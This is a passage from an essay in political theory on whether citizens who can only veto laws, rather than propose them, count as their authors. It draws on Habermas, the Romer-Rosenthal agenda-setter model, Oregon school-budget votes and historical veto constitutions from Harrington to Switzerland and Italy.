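Citizens don't have to draft anything on this account. The cleaners never saw the text of the exemption before the council published it, and most residents never wrote a letter. Flynn places the requirement that addressees also be authors in the exchange between the public sphere and the bodies that decide. For that exchange to work, citizens' reasons must be able to put a subject on the agenda and to change the content of a bill. (The philosopher Cristina Lafont has asked whether citizens who defer blindly to other people's decisions can still be said to govern themselves.)

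Habermas's emphasis on refusal might give some encouragement to a defender of the veto-only role. He thinks people are free in communication because they can answer yes or no to what others claim, and Baynes notes that he calls this the "anarchistic core" of communicative freedom. But saying no in an argument invites a reply. If the cleaner says the charge is unfair, the official has to answer her and may have to offer something better. Someone who votes no on a finished bill doesn't have to give a reason, and the drafter doesn't have to ask for one, so the drafter may not know whether people disliked the amount, the hours or the whole idea.

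Residents with only a veto could still hold a lively debate, and a sensible drafter would follow it to avoid losing the vote. Their reasons might then shape the bill thoroughly. But this would depend on the drafter's prudence, and would work best on subjects where the drafter wanted a new law. If the drafter was content with the present rules, residents could argue for an exemption for years without giving the drafter a reason to write it. Habermas requires a legally constituted process, so a drafter's habit of listening would not be enough.

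His early criticism of technocracy, or rule by experts, supports the same conclusion. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he objected to treating growth, stability and security as fixed aims that politicians need only ask experts how to achieve. People then never discuss what sort of growth or security they want, or why. A drafter who takes "less traffic" as given might offer the town a series of excellent bills without ever letting it discuss whether traffic is its main problem. Whether an AI system could take part in such a discussion is a separate question.

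### Who authorised the first procedure?

Michelman raised the best-known objection to Habermas's account. Debate makes laws legitimate only if the debate is fair, and whether it is fair depends on other laws, including those on elections, free speech, property, families and access to the media. Those laws must be legitimate too, so citizens must have made them through a fair process, which depended on still earlier laws. This leads back to a founding assembly, which can't have authorised the rules by which its own members were chosen. If each procedure needs an earlier legitimate procedure, then no people ever became the author of its laws.

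Michelman argues that reasonable people disagree about which rules are fair, for example about whether private money in elections distorts debate, so it doesn't help to say that everyone can see which ones are. Actual foundings make the problem worse. In *The Logic of Legitimacy*, Zurn (2010) points out that the framers of the United States Constitution ignored the amendment procedure then in force, and that the founding settlement protected slavery and gave slaves no voice. After the Second World War, the Allies virtually imposed new constitutions on Germany and Japan.

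In his 2001 essay, Habermas argues that a democratic constitution is a project that each generation continues. This turns the regress towards the future, rather than trying to stop it by appealing to objective moral truths. The founders begin to spell out the system of rights, and later legislators adapt it to new circumstances and correct earlier mistakes. The process may be interrupted or relapse, but in the long run citizens must be able to understand it as a learning process that corrects itself. He mentions the New Deal in the United States as a period of successful reform, and describes how groups without a voice gain one, at first amid bitter controversy. Once the conflict has died down, he says, all sides recognise that including these groups made the democratic process more legitimate.

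This works only if later generations are "in the same boat" as the founders. They must be able to see the founders as having pursued the same aim, to form an association of free and equal people who make their own laws. Citizens can then use that aim to criticise both their own institutions and the founders' text.

Part of this reply is convincing. People who wanted to found a self-governing association would not need to vote first on whether everyone's voice should count equally, because an assembly that denied this would not be founding such an association. Much of the regress concerns more detailed rules, such as how to draw constituencies, which a people can improve over time. Zurn adds that the objection treats legitimacy as all or nothing. If legitimacy comes in degrees, an imperfect procedure can produce a somewhat better one.

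The claim that today's citizens are in the "same boat" as the founders is harder to accept. Zurn asks what has to stay the same, and suggests that an American today might reasonably deny sharing a project with founders who shut out so many people. India and South Africa became constitutional democracies although their British and apartheid rulers had not intended it. If legitimacy depended on democratic intentions at the start, these states could never have gained it. Zurn proposes asking whether a state's institutions have corrected their faults and are likely to go on doing so, instead of asking what its founders intended.

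Habermas's reply was meant to show how citizens can be authors of their constitution, but in Zurn's repaired version, authorship at the founding no longer matters in itself. Zurn accepts that who wrote a constitution, and how, matters only so far as it affects what the constitution goes on to do. On his view, even a constitution that foreigners imposed could in principle be legitimate, though he thinks imposed constitutions usually fail because they don't really let the conquered people govern itself.

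Someone who died in slavery in the 1850s did not become an author of American law when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. It is also optimistic to say that all sides come to recognise reforms as progress, since many white Southerners spent the following decades undoing them. Habermas can show how a constitution may become the citizens' own over time, but that doesn't show it was theirs when officials first enforced it.

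His reply also sets a condition that a veto can't meet. A constitution learns, in his sense, when people it has left out make their complaint heard and get the rules changed. A veto gives an excluded group no way to start such a correction, and it may even help a contented majority block one.

### Public debate online

The argument has assumed that citizens share a public sphere in which complaints can reach those who decide. Habermas (2006) named two conditions for this in countries where most people follow politics through the media. The media system must regulate itself and be independent of its social surroundings, and the audience must be able to respond to what well-informed elites are saying. He had worried about this since his first book, in 1962, which described how the public of eighteenth-century coffeehouses and journals gave way to an audience that mostly consumed commercial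 mass media.

In a 2022 article on digital media, Habermas wrote that printing had made everyone a potential reader and digital platforms were making everyone a potential author. It had taken centuries for most people to learn to read, and he doubted that people had yet learned to be authors. He suspected that those who rely only on social media were getting used to closed, half-private exchanges and losing their sense of a public sphere in which citizens address everyone. If so, he wrote, a precondition of deliberative politics was in danger among a growing part of the population.

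In his last writings, Habermas said that citizens must be able to recognise a connection between the concerns they voice and what the government does. Baynes writes that the core of Habermas's model collapses if platform owners shape public opinion more than good information does. Habermas still saw some grounds for optimism, though critics doubt that his remedies are sufficient. The danger applies to a veto too, since a misinformed public can refuse a good bill, but it is more serious for Habermas's theory because public debate must also supply the ideas for bills.

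Since Habermas's death, commentators have disagreed about how much of his theory survives. In *What Jürgen Habermas leaves behind*, Müller (2026) recalls the old complaint, especially from the left, that Habermas was too rationalist, and says that his vision of friendly coexistence seems utterly unrealistic amid today's culture wars. Finlayson is more admiring, and considers the claim that citizens must be able to see themselves, in a meaningful sense, as authors of the rules they obey to be the most radical and imaginative idea in *Between Facts and Norms*.

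Baynes thinks readers have underrated how radical the two-track model is, but his account of it puts less weight on authorship. He holds that a law's legitimacy depends mainly on whether good reasons arise among the public and reach those who decide, and only indirectly on how many citizens take part. Equal participation matters because it helps produce such reasons. On this reading, the law on the early-morning charge is as legitimate for a resident who never spoke about it as for the cleaner who complained, though it is harder to say in what sense the resident wrote it.

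## What the power to propose is worth against the power to refuse

A drafter who wants a bill to pass has to write something the residents will accept, so even residents who can only refuse have some influence over the law. How much they have depends largely on what happens if they refuse. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this for public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a single budget, which voters can only accept or reject.

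### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In the town, the drafter names a charge and the residents vote on it. If most vote no, the town falls back on the reversion point, usually the existing charge. Each resident has an ideal charge and votes for whichever option is closer to it. We assume at first that the drafter knows what everyone wants, everyone votes, and there is only one ballot.

The median resident is the one in the middle when residents are ranked by the charge they want. Whenever the town chooses between two charges, the one she prefers wins, because everyone on one side of her votes as she does. If the choice is between £2 and £7, for example, everyone who wants more than £4.50 votes for £7. If she is one of them, so is more than half the town. The drafter therefore has to satisfy only her.

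Let m be the charge she wants, p the charge the drafter wants and q the reversion point, with q < m < p. She will accept a charge above m if it is no further from m than q is, so the most she will accept is m + (m − q), or 2m − q. The drafter proposes that amount or p, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the median resident wants a charge of £5. The last two columns show how much closer to £5 each power brings the charge than it would be if the drafter could simply impose one.

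| Charge if residents refuse | Charge the drafter wants | Result with a veto | Gain from the veto | Further gain if residents could propose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | £9 | £8 | £1 | £3 |
| £4.50 | £9 | £5.50 | £3.50 | 50p |
| £0 | £9 | £9 | nothing | £4 |
| £2 | £1 | £2 | £1 | £3 |

If refusal leaves the charge at £2, the median resident, whose ideal is £5, will accept a charge of up to £8, since £8 is as far above her ideal as £2 is below it. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, but without that assumption the drafter could still propose £7.99. If refusal means no charge at all, she will accept up to £10, so the drafter gets the full £9. If residents could put their own texts to the vote, the charge would be £5 in both cases, because a majority prefers £5 to any other charge.

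In the last row the drafter wants to cut the charge from £2 to £1. The residents would refuse, since £1 is even further from £5. Most of them would vote to raise the charge to £5, but the drafter has no reason to offer that, so nothing comes to a vote and the charge stays at £2. The same thing happens if the charge is £6 and the drafter wants £9. Residents would refuse any increase, and nobody will offer them a reduction. Geneva's citizens were in this position with their old taxes.

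### What refusing costs

The veto guarantees the median resident that no bill can leave her worse off than the reversion point would. But a bad reversion point makes this a weak guarantee. As Romer and Rosenthal put it, the worse the status quo, the greater the threat that the proposer can make.

They illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and pay for the new one with a special levy. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve. A cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the condition of the old one, provided a replacement was worth building. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a design so expensive that they would all have preferred a cheaper one.

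A wider veto can therefore leave voters worse off. Suppose the drafter may impose a charge of up to £4.50 without asking anyone, and needs a vote only to go higher. The reversion point is then £4.50 and the result is £5.50. If the residents now win the right to vote on the whole charge, refusal leaves the town with no charge and a centre full of traffic, and the drafter can get £9. Romer and Rosenthal call this result seemingly perverse, but it happens because most residents would rather accept a £9 charge than have none.

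Once the residents have accepted £8, it becomes the existing charge. If half the traffic disappears and most of them come to want £3, they can't even get back to £2. An obvious remedy is to have every law expire after a few years unless the residents vote for it again. When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, the United States Congress was considering a bill that would have required federal programmes to be justified from zero every five years. They thought it might strengthen the agencies it was meant to control, because legislators who had to choose between a large budget and none would approve the large one. Expiry dates suit laws that people could live without, but they would lower the reversion point to zero for a charge the town needs.

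Defenders of ratification could say that a town, unlike the phone customer who clicks "accept", can live with its present rules. In the model, the strength of this answer depends heavily on what those rules are. If the charge stays at £4.50 when residents refuse a proposal, those who vote for £5.50 have come close to choosing that higher charge, but if refusal leaves them with nothing, they accept £9 for much the same reason that the phone customer clicks "accept".

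### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal suggested Oregon as a test. State law let each school district levy a certain amount without a vote, but the district had to ask voters every year for anything above it. This amount grew by 6 per cent a year from a base tied to the district's 1916 spending. By the 1970s some districts could therefore raise a substantial sum without a vote, while many could raise little or nothing, and no school board could change this. If budgets reflected what the median voter wanted, a district's 1916 spending should not affect them. If officials were making take-it-or-leave-it offers, districts with a low reversion point (the amount they could levy if voters refused) should spend more than similar districts with a higher one.

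In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971, allowing for income, local tax costs and the number of children per family. They estimated that schools could not open on less than about $211 per student. Where the reversion point was just below that level, so that a refusal would close the schools, officials proposed budgets about 14 per cent higher than where it was just above. The average first proposal was $957 per student and the typical yes vote was about 53 per cent, which is consistent with officials asking for nearly as much as they could get. They estimated that asking for another $50 per student would have cut the yes vote to about 45 per cent.

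Above the closure level, however, proposals rose slightly as the reversion point improved, whereas under the simple model they should fall or stay the same. Romer and Rosenthal had already argued that uncertainty about turnout could make the effect positive or negative. The clearest support for the model therefore comes from the threat of closure, and the evidence for the finer gradations in the town example is weaker.

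Voters' mistaken beliefs also strengthened the officials' position. The state gave districts grants averaging $229 per student, but voters behaved as if this money did not exist. Had they known about it, they would have believed that nearly all the districts were above the closure level. An official can therefore benefit from a reversion point that only looks bad, so residents with a veto need to know what refusing a bill would do, as well as what the bill would do.

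Oregon schools closed nine times between 1976 and 1987 because voters refused the money, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. In May 1987 Oregonians approved a "safety net", which Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures* describes as letting districts levy up to the last amount that voters had approved. Officials still wrote the proposals and voters could still only accept or refuse them, but after a refusal districts could now fall back on that amount instead of closing schools. This change in the consequence of refusal is a better test than a comparison between districts, which may differ in ways that researchers can't measure.

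In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared the votes before and after the change. They found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to use the reversion point to win approval for relatively large budgets. The model predicts this when the charge after a refusal rises from £0 to £4.50.

The safety net didn't give voters the schools they wanted, though. It froze budgets in cash terms while costs kept rising, and critics soon called it a safety noose. Mathis (1989) reported in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* that 48 districts had come under it. One of them, Josephine County, had laid off 65 employees and had no music, art or physical education teachers. Some voters there may have wanted this, but others may have wanted a smaller increase than officials had asked for, and they had no way to put one on the ballot.

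Most of this research comes from the people who built the model. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* offers some independent support. It finds that large Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986 used low reversion budgets and implicit threats of closure to get more than voters wanted. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) examined 544 New York districts and found that large ones behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones proposed something closer to what the median voter wanted. Perhaps superintendents in small districts meet their voters more often and come to want roughly what they want, though voters in large districts may also disagree more among themselves. If p is close to m, it matters little who has the power to propose.

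### Where citizens can propose

A veto can be very effective when voters lose little by using it. In many Swiss cantons, the states that make up the country, the government can't start a new spending programme until the citizens approve it. Feld and Matsusaka's *Budget Referendums and Government Spending* uses records from 1980 to 1998 to estimate that these compulsory votes cut spending by 19 per cent in the median canton. Voters who reject a new concert hall still keep their schools and roads. Cantonal governments also seem to want to spend more than their citizens do, and a veto works well against a proposer who keeps asking for more.

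American states offer a natural comparison for the power to propose, because about half of them have the popular initiative, which lets citizens put a text of their own to a binding vote. In *Fiscal Effects of the Voter Initiative*, Matsusaka found that over some thirty years, spending was about 4 per cent lower in states with the initiative, and that more of it took place at local instead of state level. The shift to local spending is perhaps the more interesting result, because voters who can only refuse a state budget cannot move spending to their local government.

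The two figures come from different countries and different kinds of government, so they don't show that a veto is worth nearly five times as much as an initiative. American states that adopted the initiative may have been spending less before they adopted it. Lower spending also isn't necessarily closer to what people want. The model predicts that the initiative raises spending where officials want less than voters do, and an average across states can hide both increases and decreases. The Swiss did not regard the veto as enough and later added a power to propose.

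An initiative does not guarantee the £5 charge either. Romer and Rosenthal remark in a note that their model also applies to California-style initiatives, because getting a new alternative onto the ballot is expensive. If only the hauliers' association can afford to collect the signatures, the town has two proposers instead of one, and a resident who wants £5 may still have to choose between charges that others have proposed.

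### Uncertainty, second votes and amendments

In the model, the drafter knows exactly what the residents want, which no real drafter does. Suppose the existing charge is £2 and the drafter thinks the median resident is equally likely to want £4 or £5. An offer of £6 passes in either case. An offer of £8 passes only if she wants £5, and otherwise the charge stays at £2. On average, offering £8 leaves the charge £4 short of the £9 the drafter wants, and offering £6 leaves it £3 short, so the drafter offers £6. If she does want £5, the charge is £2 lower than it would have been had the drafter known. Montesquieu counted an outsider's ignorance of a town as a reason not to let him make its laws. Here that ignorance protects the residents, since a drafter who studied them more closely could write a better bill or just ask for more.

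A second vote can undo that protection, because the drafter can ask for £8 first and fall back to £6 only if residents refuse. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended the model to uncertain turnout and repeated votes, and concluded that an official should plan a series of falling requests. Residents who expected this could refuse £8 and wait for £6, but in the model they don't think ahead.

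Oregon school districts hardly reduced their budget requests after voters rejected them. Of the 42 districts in the study by Ladha and colleagues that lost the first vote, 19 proposed the same budget or a slightly larger one, and only 10 cut it by more than 2 per cent. All 42 eventually passed a budget, four of them on the fourth attempt. The study suggests that more supporters turned out as the prospect of school closures came nearer, and that some opponents changed their minds. The power to refuse is weak if officials can hold another vote a few weeks later, at least when delay hurts the voters more than the officials.

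A power to amend would help voters a good deal. Garrett and McCubbins, in *When Voters Make Laws*, point out that voters who face a local bond measure can't move it closer to what they want, and may have to choose between overcrowded schools and whatever bond is on the ballot. If the town's residents could amend the drafter's £8 bill, they would change it to £5. But they could do this only if the drafter sent them a bill, and a drafter who prefers the existing charge won't.

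Amending a proposal can also kill it. Carpenter (2023), in *Agenda Democracy*, recalls how Chauncey Depew, a senator from New York, slowed the campaign for the direct election of US senators by tying the measure to federal enforcement of voting rights, which southern senators would not accept. Depew may have sincerely been trying to get race onto the agenda, but the political scientist William Riker believed he was manoeuvring to keep the public from getting a simple vote on something it wanted.

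The drafter can gain much more when a bill covers several things, because there may no longer be a single result like £5 that beats every other. Suppose the charge raises £90,000 a year, and three neighbourhoods of equal size, Eastside, Westside and Northside, get £30,000 each. The drafter favours Northside, but begins with a bill that gives Eastside and Westside £45,000 each and Northside nothing. Eastside and Westside vote for it. The next bill gives Eastside £60,000, Westside nothing and Northside £30,000, and passes with the votes of Eastside and Northside. The last gives Eastside nothing, Westside £5,000 and Northside £85,000, and passes because Westside and Northside both gain by it.

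Each bill passed with the votes of two-thirds of the town, yet two-thirds are now worse off than at the start. Eastside and Westside would like to go back to equal shares, but only the drafter can propose that. They could have prevented this by refusing the first bill, if they had seen where it would lead. Voters who look ahead are much harder to exploit, but looking ahead is hard when they get one finished bill at a time and don't know what the drafter will propose next.

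### Who controls the agenda

Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy, made control of the agenda one of his criteria for a democratic process in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). In a passage that Carpenter quotes, Dahl requires that the people have the "exclusive opportunity to decide how matters are to be placed on the agenda". He listed this separately from equal votes at the decisive stage. A process can provide equal votes without giving people control of the agenda, as in the town, where residents have equal votes on £8 but no chance to vote on £5.

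Dahl's wording doesn't require citizens to write bills. It seems to let them leave that work to officials, as long as the citizens make that decision themselves and can reverse it. Putterman and Scott argued over whether Rousseau's citizens could remain sovereign if magistrates held the right to propose laws. On Dahl's criterion, the answer would depend on whether the citizens could take that right back. The town's residents can't take it back, because doing so would also require a bill from the drafter.

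The idea is much older than Dahl. According to Landauer (2023), in *Demos (a)kurios*, elite theorists and ordinary democrats in ancient Greece agreed that a democracy needs institutions in which ordinary citizens decide, and must spread the power to set the agenda widely among them. Landauer adds that Aristotle made control of the agenda central to being in charge of a city. On this view, an assembly that only voted on what a few men sent it would be at best partly democratic.

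Carpenter complains that political scientists have since come to study agendas and democracy separately. Those who study agendas mostly ask how elites restrict them, while theorists of democracy write about elections, rights and deliberation. He wants to reconnect the subjects by asking how closely a country's working agenda matches the one its people would choose, and whether people can contest and change it. He calls this agenda democracy and treats it as a matter of degree. Every agenda leaves things out, and he accepts that some omissions may serve the public better. But he thinks that a significant minority, not only the majority, should be able to raise its concerns, and that a gap between the working agenda and the one people would choose is worse if it lasts.

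One reason he gives is practical. If the agenda doesn't reflect what people care about, the laws probably won't either, as happens in the model when the drafter is happy with the existing charge. His other reason, taken from Urbinati, is that democracy involves an equal voice as well as an equal vote. A resident whose complaint never reaches the ballot lacks an equal voice, even if the drafter happens to propose the law she wanted.

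Carpenter's account also gives reason to doubt that citizens of ordinary democracies already have the power to propose. Party leaders keep awkward questions from coming to a vote, and lobbyists compete for legislators' limited time. Southern members of Congress kept slavery, and later civil rights, off the national agenda for long periods. Yet people with no formal power to propose sometimes changed what legislatures discussed. Opponents of slavery in Britain and the United States sent mass petitions asking legislators to take up the subject, which many legislators thought they could not or should not address. By the 1850s, the issues the petitioners had raised were the basis of a new American party.

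A town whose residents had only a veto could also let them petition. But the American petitioners wrote to an assembly with many members, any of whom might take up their cause, and voters could eventually elect more members who supported it. In the town, every petition for a £5 charge would go to the same drafter, who may want the charge to stay at £2.

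## Constitutions that gave the people only a veto

Several constitution-makers have put the people, or a large assembly representing them, in roughly the position of the town's residents. Two of the best-known designs were never used. Others were in force for decades, long enough to show how often people refuse laws and whether they remain satisfied with only the power to refuse.

### Harrington's cake

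In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), Harrington designed a constitution for an imaginary England without a king. A senate of 300 debates public business and draws up proposals, and a popular assembly of 1,050 deputies votes on them. Only the richer citizens can become senators. The deputies may not debate, and a council has the power to execute anyone who tries to introduce debate among them.

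Harrington defended this division of work with a story about two girls sharing a cake. One cuts it and the other chooses a piece, so the first girl cuts evenly to avoid being left with the smaller piece. In the same way, the senate divides and the people choose. By "dividing" Harrington meant debating, which separates things that look alike and weighs the reasons for each. He wrote that if the senate also chose, the people would be little better off than a girl whose friend kept the whole cake.

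The comparison breaks down when the people vote on a single bill. When dividing the cake, the second girl chooses between two pieces and the first gets the other. With a bill, the first girl offers one piece and says they will throw the cake away if her friend refuses it. A friend who cares only about cake will accept one slice in ten, since the alternative is none. And if the first girl already has eight slices and refusal changes nothing, she has no reason to offer any. The drafter of the road charge beat the residents in both these ways.

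In *Oceana*, James Harrington compares a senate that proposes laws and a people that votes on them to two girls sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. The girl who cuts has a reason to cut evenly, because she gets the piece her friend leaves. Requiring the senate to offer two bills instead of one wouldn't repair the argument, because nobody has to live under the bill the people reject. The senate could pair the law it wants with a dreadful one.

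Harrington's people have other protections. Each year a third of the senators leave office and go back to living under the laws they proposed, and voters choose their successors. The deputies can also answer "non-sincere", as Harrington called it, instead of yes or no, and if most of them do, the senate has to reopen the debate. This gives the deputies slightly more power over ratification than the town's residents have, although ordinary citizens only elect the deputies and don't hold that power themselves.

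### Forty days to object

The French constitution of June 1793 gave citizens the power to refuse laws. They were to meet in local "primary assemblies" of 200 to 600 voters. The elected legislature could issue decrees on its own authority on matters such as public safety and unforeseen spending. But on civil and criminal law, taxes and declarations of war, it could only propose bills, which it had to send to every commune.

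According to Komáromi (2015), in *Establishment, Evolution and Interaction of Modern Direct Democratic Traditions*, the assemblies then had forty days to object. The bill became law unless a tenth of the assemblies objected in each of at least half the departments plus one. If that many objected, the legislature had to call all the assemblies together for a vote. The constitution, which the Amis de Robespierre have put online as *Acte constitutionnel*, requires citizens to vote yes or no on laws, so they could not have amended the bill at this stage either.

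In a country of eighty equal departments, objections from about one assembly in twenty could force a national vote if they came from 41 departments. But a bill opposed by every assembly in forty departments, and by none elsewhere, would become law without a vote. The framers evidently worried more about one region delaying the rest than about passing a law that half the country opposed.

A bill became law unless enough assemblies objected, in which case it needed a majority to pass. The power to block could therefore turn into a power to ratify. The same share of assemblies could also demand a vote on whether to revise the constitution, though a convention would then have written the revision.

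Voters approved the constitution overwhelmingly, on a turnout of about a third, but the National Convention then suspended it because of the national emergency, so nobody knows how any of this would have worked. The constitution that replaced it in 1795 let the assemblies vote only on constitutional amendments, and only after both houses of the legislature had completed a nine-year procedure.

Napoleon then showed how little a ratifying vote can be worth. In 1799 he issued a new constitution by decree and afterwards asked citizens to approve it by signing a yes or a no register in front of local officials. According to Komáromi, about a quarter of them took part, and the government added several hundred thousand votes. Voters had the power to ratify only on paper, because they could not have kept the old constitution by voting no and had good reason to be afraid of trying.

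### The veto in St Gallen

In January 1831 an assembly was writing a constitution for St Gallen, a canton in eastern Switzerland. Most members wanted elected representatives to make the laws. Moeckli's *Sachabstimmungen machen noch keine direkte Demokratie* ("votes on issues don't yet make a direct democracy") describes how 600 farmers from the Rhine valley, armed with sticks and led by an innkeeper, gathered outside and demanded district assemblies in which citizens would make the laws themselves.

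Deploige's *The Referendum in Switzerland* (1898) reports the debate inside. Felix Diog, who spoke for the democrats, wanted citizens to vote on every law and to propose their own bills. He thought a veto was not enough, because sovereignty also included "the positive right of commanding what one wishes". His opponents said that if he were consistent he would want the people to govern and to judge as well. Diog answered, much as Rousseau might have, that he didn't mind who carried out the laws as long as the people decided what the laws were. Others objected that most voters had neither the education nor the leisure to legislate and would come under the control of demagogues.

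The assembly defeated the democrats by 75 votes to 66 and adopted a compromise from Anton Henne, who thought the masses unfit to make political decisions. Henne cited the tribunes of ancient Rome as his model, but Moeckli thinks he obviously took the idea from the French constitution of 1793. Article 3 of the St Gallen constitution declared that "the people themselves exercise the legislative power", and then defined this power as a right to refuse to recognise a law.

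Citizens had forty-five days to refuse a law. Fifty citizens of a commune had to demand a meeting, and anyone who stayed away counted as a supporter of the law. A commune's votes against the law counted toward the cantonal total only if they came from a majority of everyone in the commune entitled to vote. To defeat the law, these votes had to exceed half of all the voters in the canton.

If 220 of a commune's 400 voters come to the meeting and reject the law by 190 to 30, the canton records no opposition there, because 190 is less than half of 400. The organisers would have done better to bring eleven more opponents to the meeting than to argue with the thirty who supported the law.

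The canton adopted the constitution by the same method, counting people who didn't vote as supporters. 9,190 voters accepted it and 11,091 rejected it, but 12,692 didn't vote, so the authorities announced that it had passed by a large majority. The Swiss government had done the same in the country's first national referendum, in 1802, turning a majority against a constitution into a majority for it. Komáromi traces this method to Rousseau's remark about universal silence, though in both votes most of the people who voted had said no.

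Over the next thirty years the citizens of St Gallen tried to stop 40 of the canton's 194 laws and succeeded with four. Moeckli calls the veto symbolic politics, a tactical concession to calm the crowd, and is surprised that it ever worked. The veto could still have been useful, because a legislature that fears one may write more careful bills. Komáromi describes modern Swiss governments doing this by bringing likely opponents into the drafting of laws. But the councillors of St Gallen had less reason to fear a veto, since nine in ten attempts failed.

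Some people thought even this veto too strong. The political writer Cherbuliez complained in 1843 that the citizens of St Gallen had used it against a liberal law on church and state. He thought the popular veto held up the most urgent reforms, as did the old system in the canton of Graubünden that referred decisions to the communes.

### How Swiss citizens gained the power to propose

Rural Basel, which had just broken away from the city, followed St Gallen in adopting a veto in 1832. The Swiss National Museum's *Direct democracy in Switzerland* (2022) describes a familiar quarrel there between a small liberal elite, which wanted the people's sovereignty to consist of electing a legislature, and a rural opposition, the "movement people", which wanted more. The movement people won their veto, but it was even harder to use than St Gallen's because two-thirds of all citizens had to reject a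 law within fifteen days.

Conservatives as well as radicals backed the veto. A conservative government introduced it in Lucerne in 1841. When conservatives proposed it in Zurich the next year, the cantonal council rejected it by 115 votes to 54, largely because liberals now distrusted it as a reactionary device. One speaker in its favour asked why people fit to vote on a whole constitution should be unfit to vote on a single law, and nobody seems to have had a good answer.

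The canton of Valais turned a blocking power into a ratification power in two small steps. From 1839 every commune had to meet after each new law, without anyone having to request it, but a law still fell only if a majority of all registered citizens rejected it. From 1844 a law took effect only if a majority of those who voted accepted it. The legislature still wrote the laws and citizens still voted yes or no, but staying at home no longer counted in a law's favor.

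The canton of Vaud went further in 1845, when it gave 8,000 citizens the right to force a vote on any question, including a new law or the repeal of an old one. Until then, only the small cantons with open-air citizens' assemblies had this right, called the popular initiative. Vaud deliberately left out the veto. One speaker argued that when voters reject a law, "the positive wishes of the country still find no expression". He also doubted that people could judge a complicated law before they had lived under it. With an initiative they could try the law and then repeal it, which a veto with a deadline does not allow.

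Most cantons did not accept a popular veto until the 1860s. By then, according to Komáromi, industrialists and large companies dominated the cantonal parliaments, which were slow to provide the help that workers and small tradesmen wanted. Railway subsidies caused particular anger. Neuchâtel had already decided in 1858 that voters must approve any large financial undertaking, after its council granted a very high subsidy to a line of purely local importance.

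In 1863 Rural Basel abolished its veto as out of date. From then on every law needed the voters' approval, and 1,500 citizens could force a vote on changing or repealing one. By 1869 Zurich, Solothurn, Thurgau and Aargau had also combined compulsory votes on laws with the initiative. In Zurich 5,000 citizens could submit a finished draft, and the council could propose a rival text but could not keep the citizens' draft off the ballot. Bern adopted the compulsory votes but not the initiative.

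The parliamentarians who had resisted gave way in stages, making concessions that Deploige considers stingy. First they offered a veto with so many conditions that it was almost unusable, then a referendum that only the council could call, and then, after much hesitation, one that citizens could call. He thinks the demand came from how the cantons had set up their governments after 1830. They had given nearly all power to a single elected chamber, with no second chamber or independent executive to restrain it, which left only the voters to do so.

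Switzerland's federal constitution went through similar steps. From 1848, voters had to approve any constitutional change, and 50,000 of them could demand a vote on whether to revise the constitution. Swissinfo's *How popular votes made Switzerland a global democracy leader* credits the same Democratic Movement with many of the improvements in the constitution of 1874. That constitution allowed 30,000 voters or eight cantons to force a vote on a federal law. Today opponents of a law need 50,000 signatures within 100 days, according to Swissinfo.

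This resembles the French scheme of 1793 more than St Gallen's. If a small minority objects, everyone gets a vote, and only the votes cast count. St Gallen had combined the two stages, so an objection had no effect unless a majority joined it.

The government learned very little about what voters wanted, even from the new referendum. In 1875 and 1877 voters rejected federal laws that would have set common rules for all the cantons on who could lose the right to vote. Paupers and bankrupts therefore went on losing their votes in some cantons and keeping them in others. Perhaps most people wanted that, or perhaps they wanted a common rule but disliked the ones proposed. A politician called Dürrenmatt suggested that voters should write their reasons on the ballot paper, and printed some examples in a newspaper. The proposal failed, partly because officials could have recognised people's handwriting.

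In 1891 Swiss citizens won the right to propose changes to particular parts of the federal constitution. According to the Swiss National Museum's *The first popular initiative* (2021), the first campaign to use this right collected about 83,000 valid signatures and was partly antisemitic. Jewish religious law requires that animals be slaughtered without being stunned first. The campaign sought to ban this practice, and voters approved the ban in 1893. If only the legislature had been able to make proposals, Jewish citizens might have been spared that vote, though the legislature might also have proposed the ban itself.

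Swiss citizens later used the initiative to restore the referendum, which they could not have done with only a veto. The federal authorities suspended popular rights during the Second World War, and afterwards most members of parliament opposed bringing them back. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The way to modern direct democracy in Switzerland*, citizens therefore launched an initiative for a return to direct democracy, which passed narrowly in 1949.

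### Repealing laws in Italy

Italian citizens can strike down old laws as well as new ones, which the Swiss vetoes did not allow. Under Article 75 of the constitution, 500,000 voters or five regional councils can force a vote on repealing all or part of a statute, unless it concerns taxes, budgets, pardons or treaties. The result counts only if at least half the electorate takes part. Parliament writes the laws, and they stay in force unless citizens organise against them, so this is a blocking power with no deadline.

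The town's residents could use this power to repeal a road charge they had come to regret, but not to replace it with a lower one, unless the wording happened to allow it.

Voters who can only repeal laws can sometimes create a new rule by deleting a few words. In June 2025 Italians voted on whether to reduce the residence that adults from outside the European Union need before they can apply for citizenship from ten years to five. *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, gives the aim as bringing Italy into line with other European countries. The existing law already set a five-year period for adults adopted by an Italian citizen, and the proposal struck out the words about adoption so that the period would apply to all adults from outside the Union. This comes close to writing a law, but it was possible only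 because the existing law already contained a five-year rule.

The other four questions that day were all on employment. One would have removed the cap of six months' pay on compensation for people unfairly dismissed by small businesses. The political party +Europa had started the citizenship question and a trade union federation the other four (Euronews, 2025). Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, whose coalition opposed the proposals, encouraged people not to vote (Shelton, 2025). With a few polling stations left to count, turnout stood at 30.58 per cent, below the quorum (9colonne, 2025). Most of those who voted supported all five proposals, but all five failed (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026). Five questions about the courts had failed in the same way in 2022, on a turnout of about 21 per cent.

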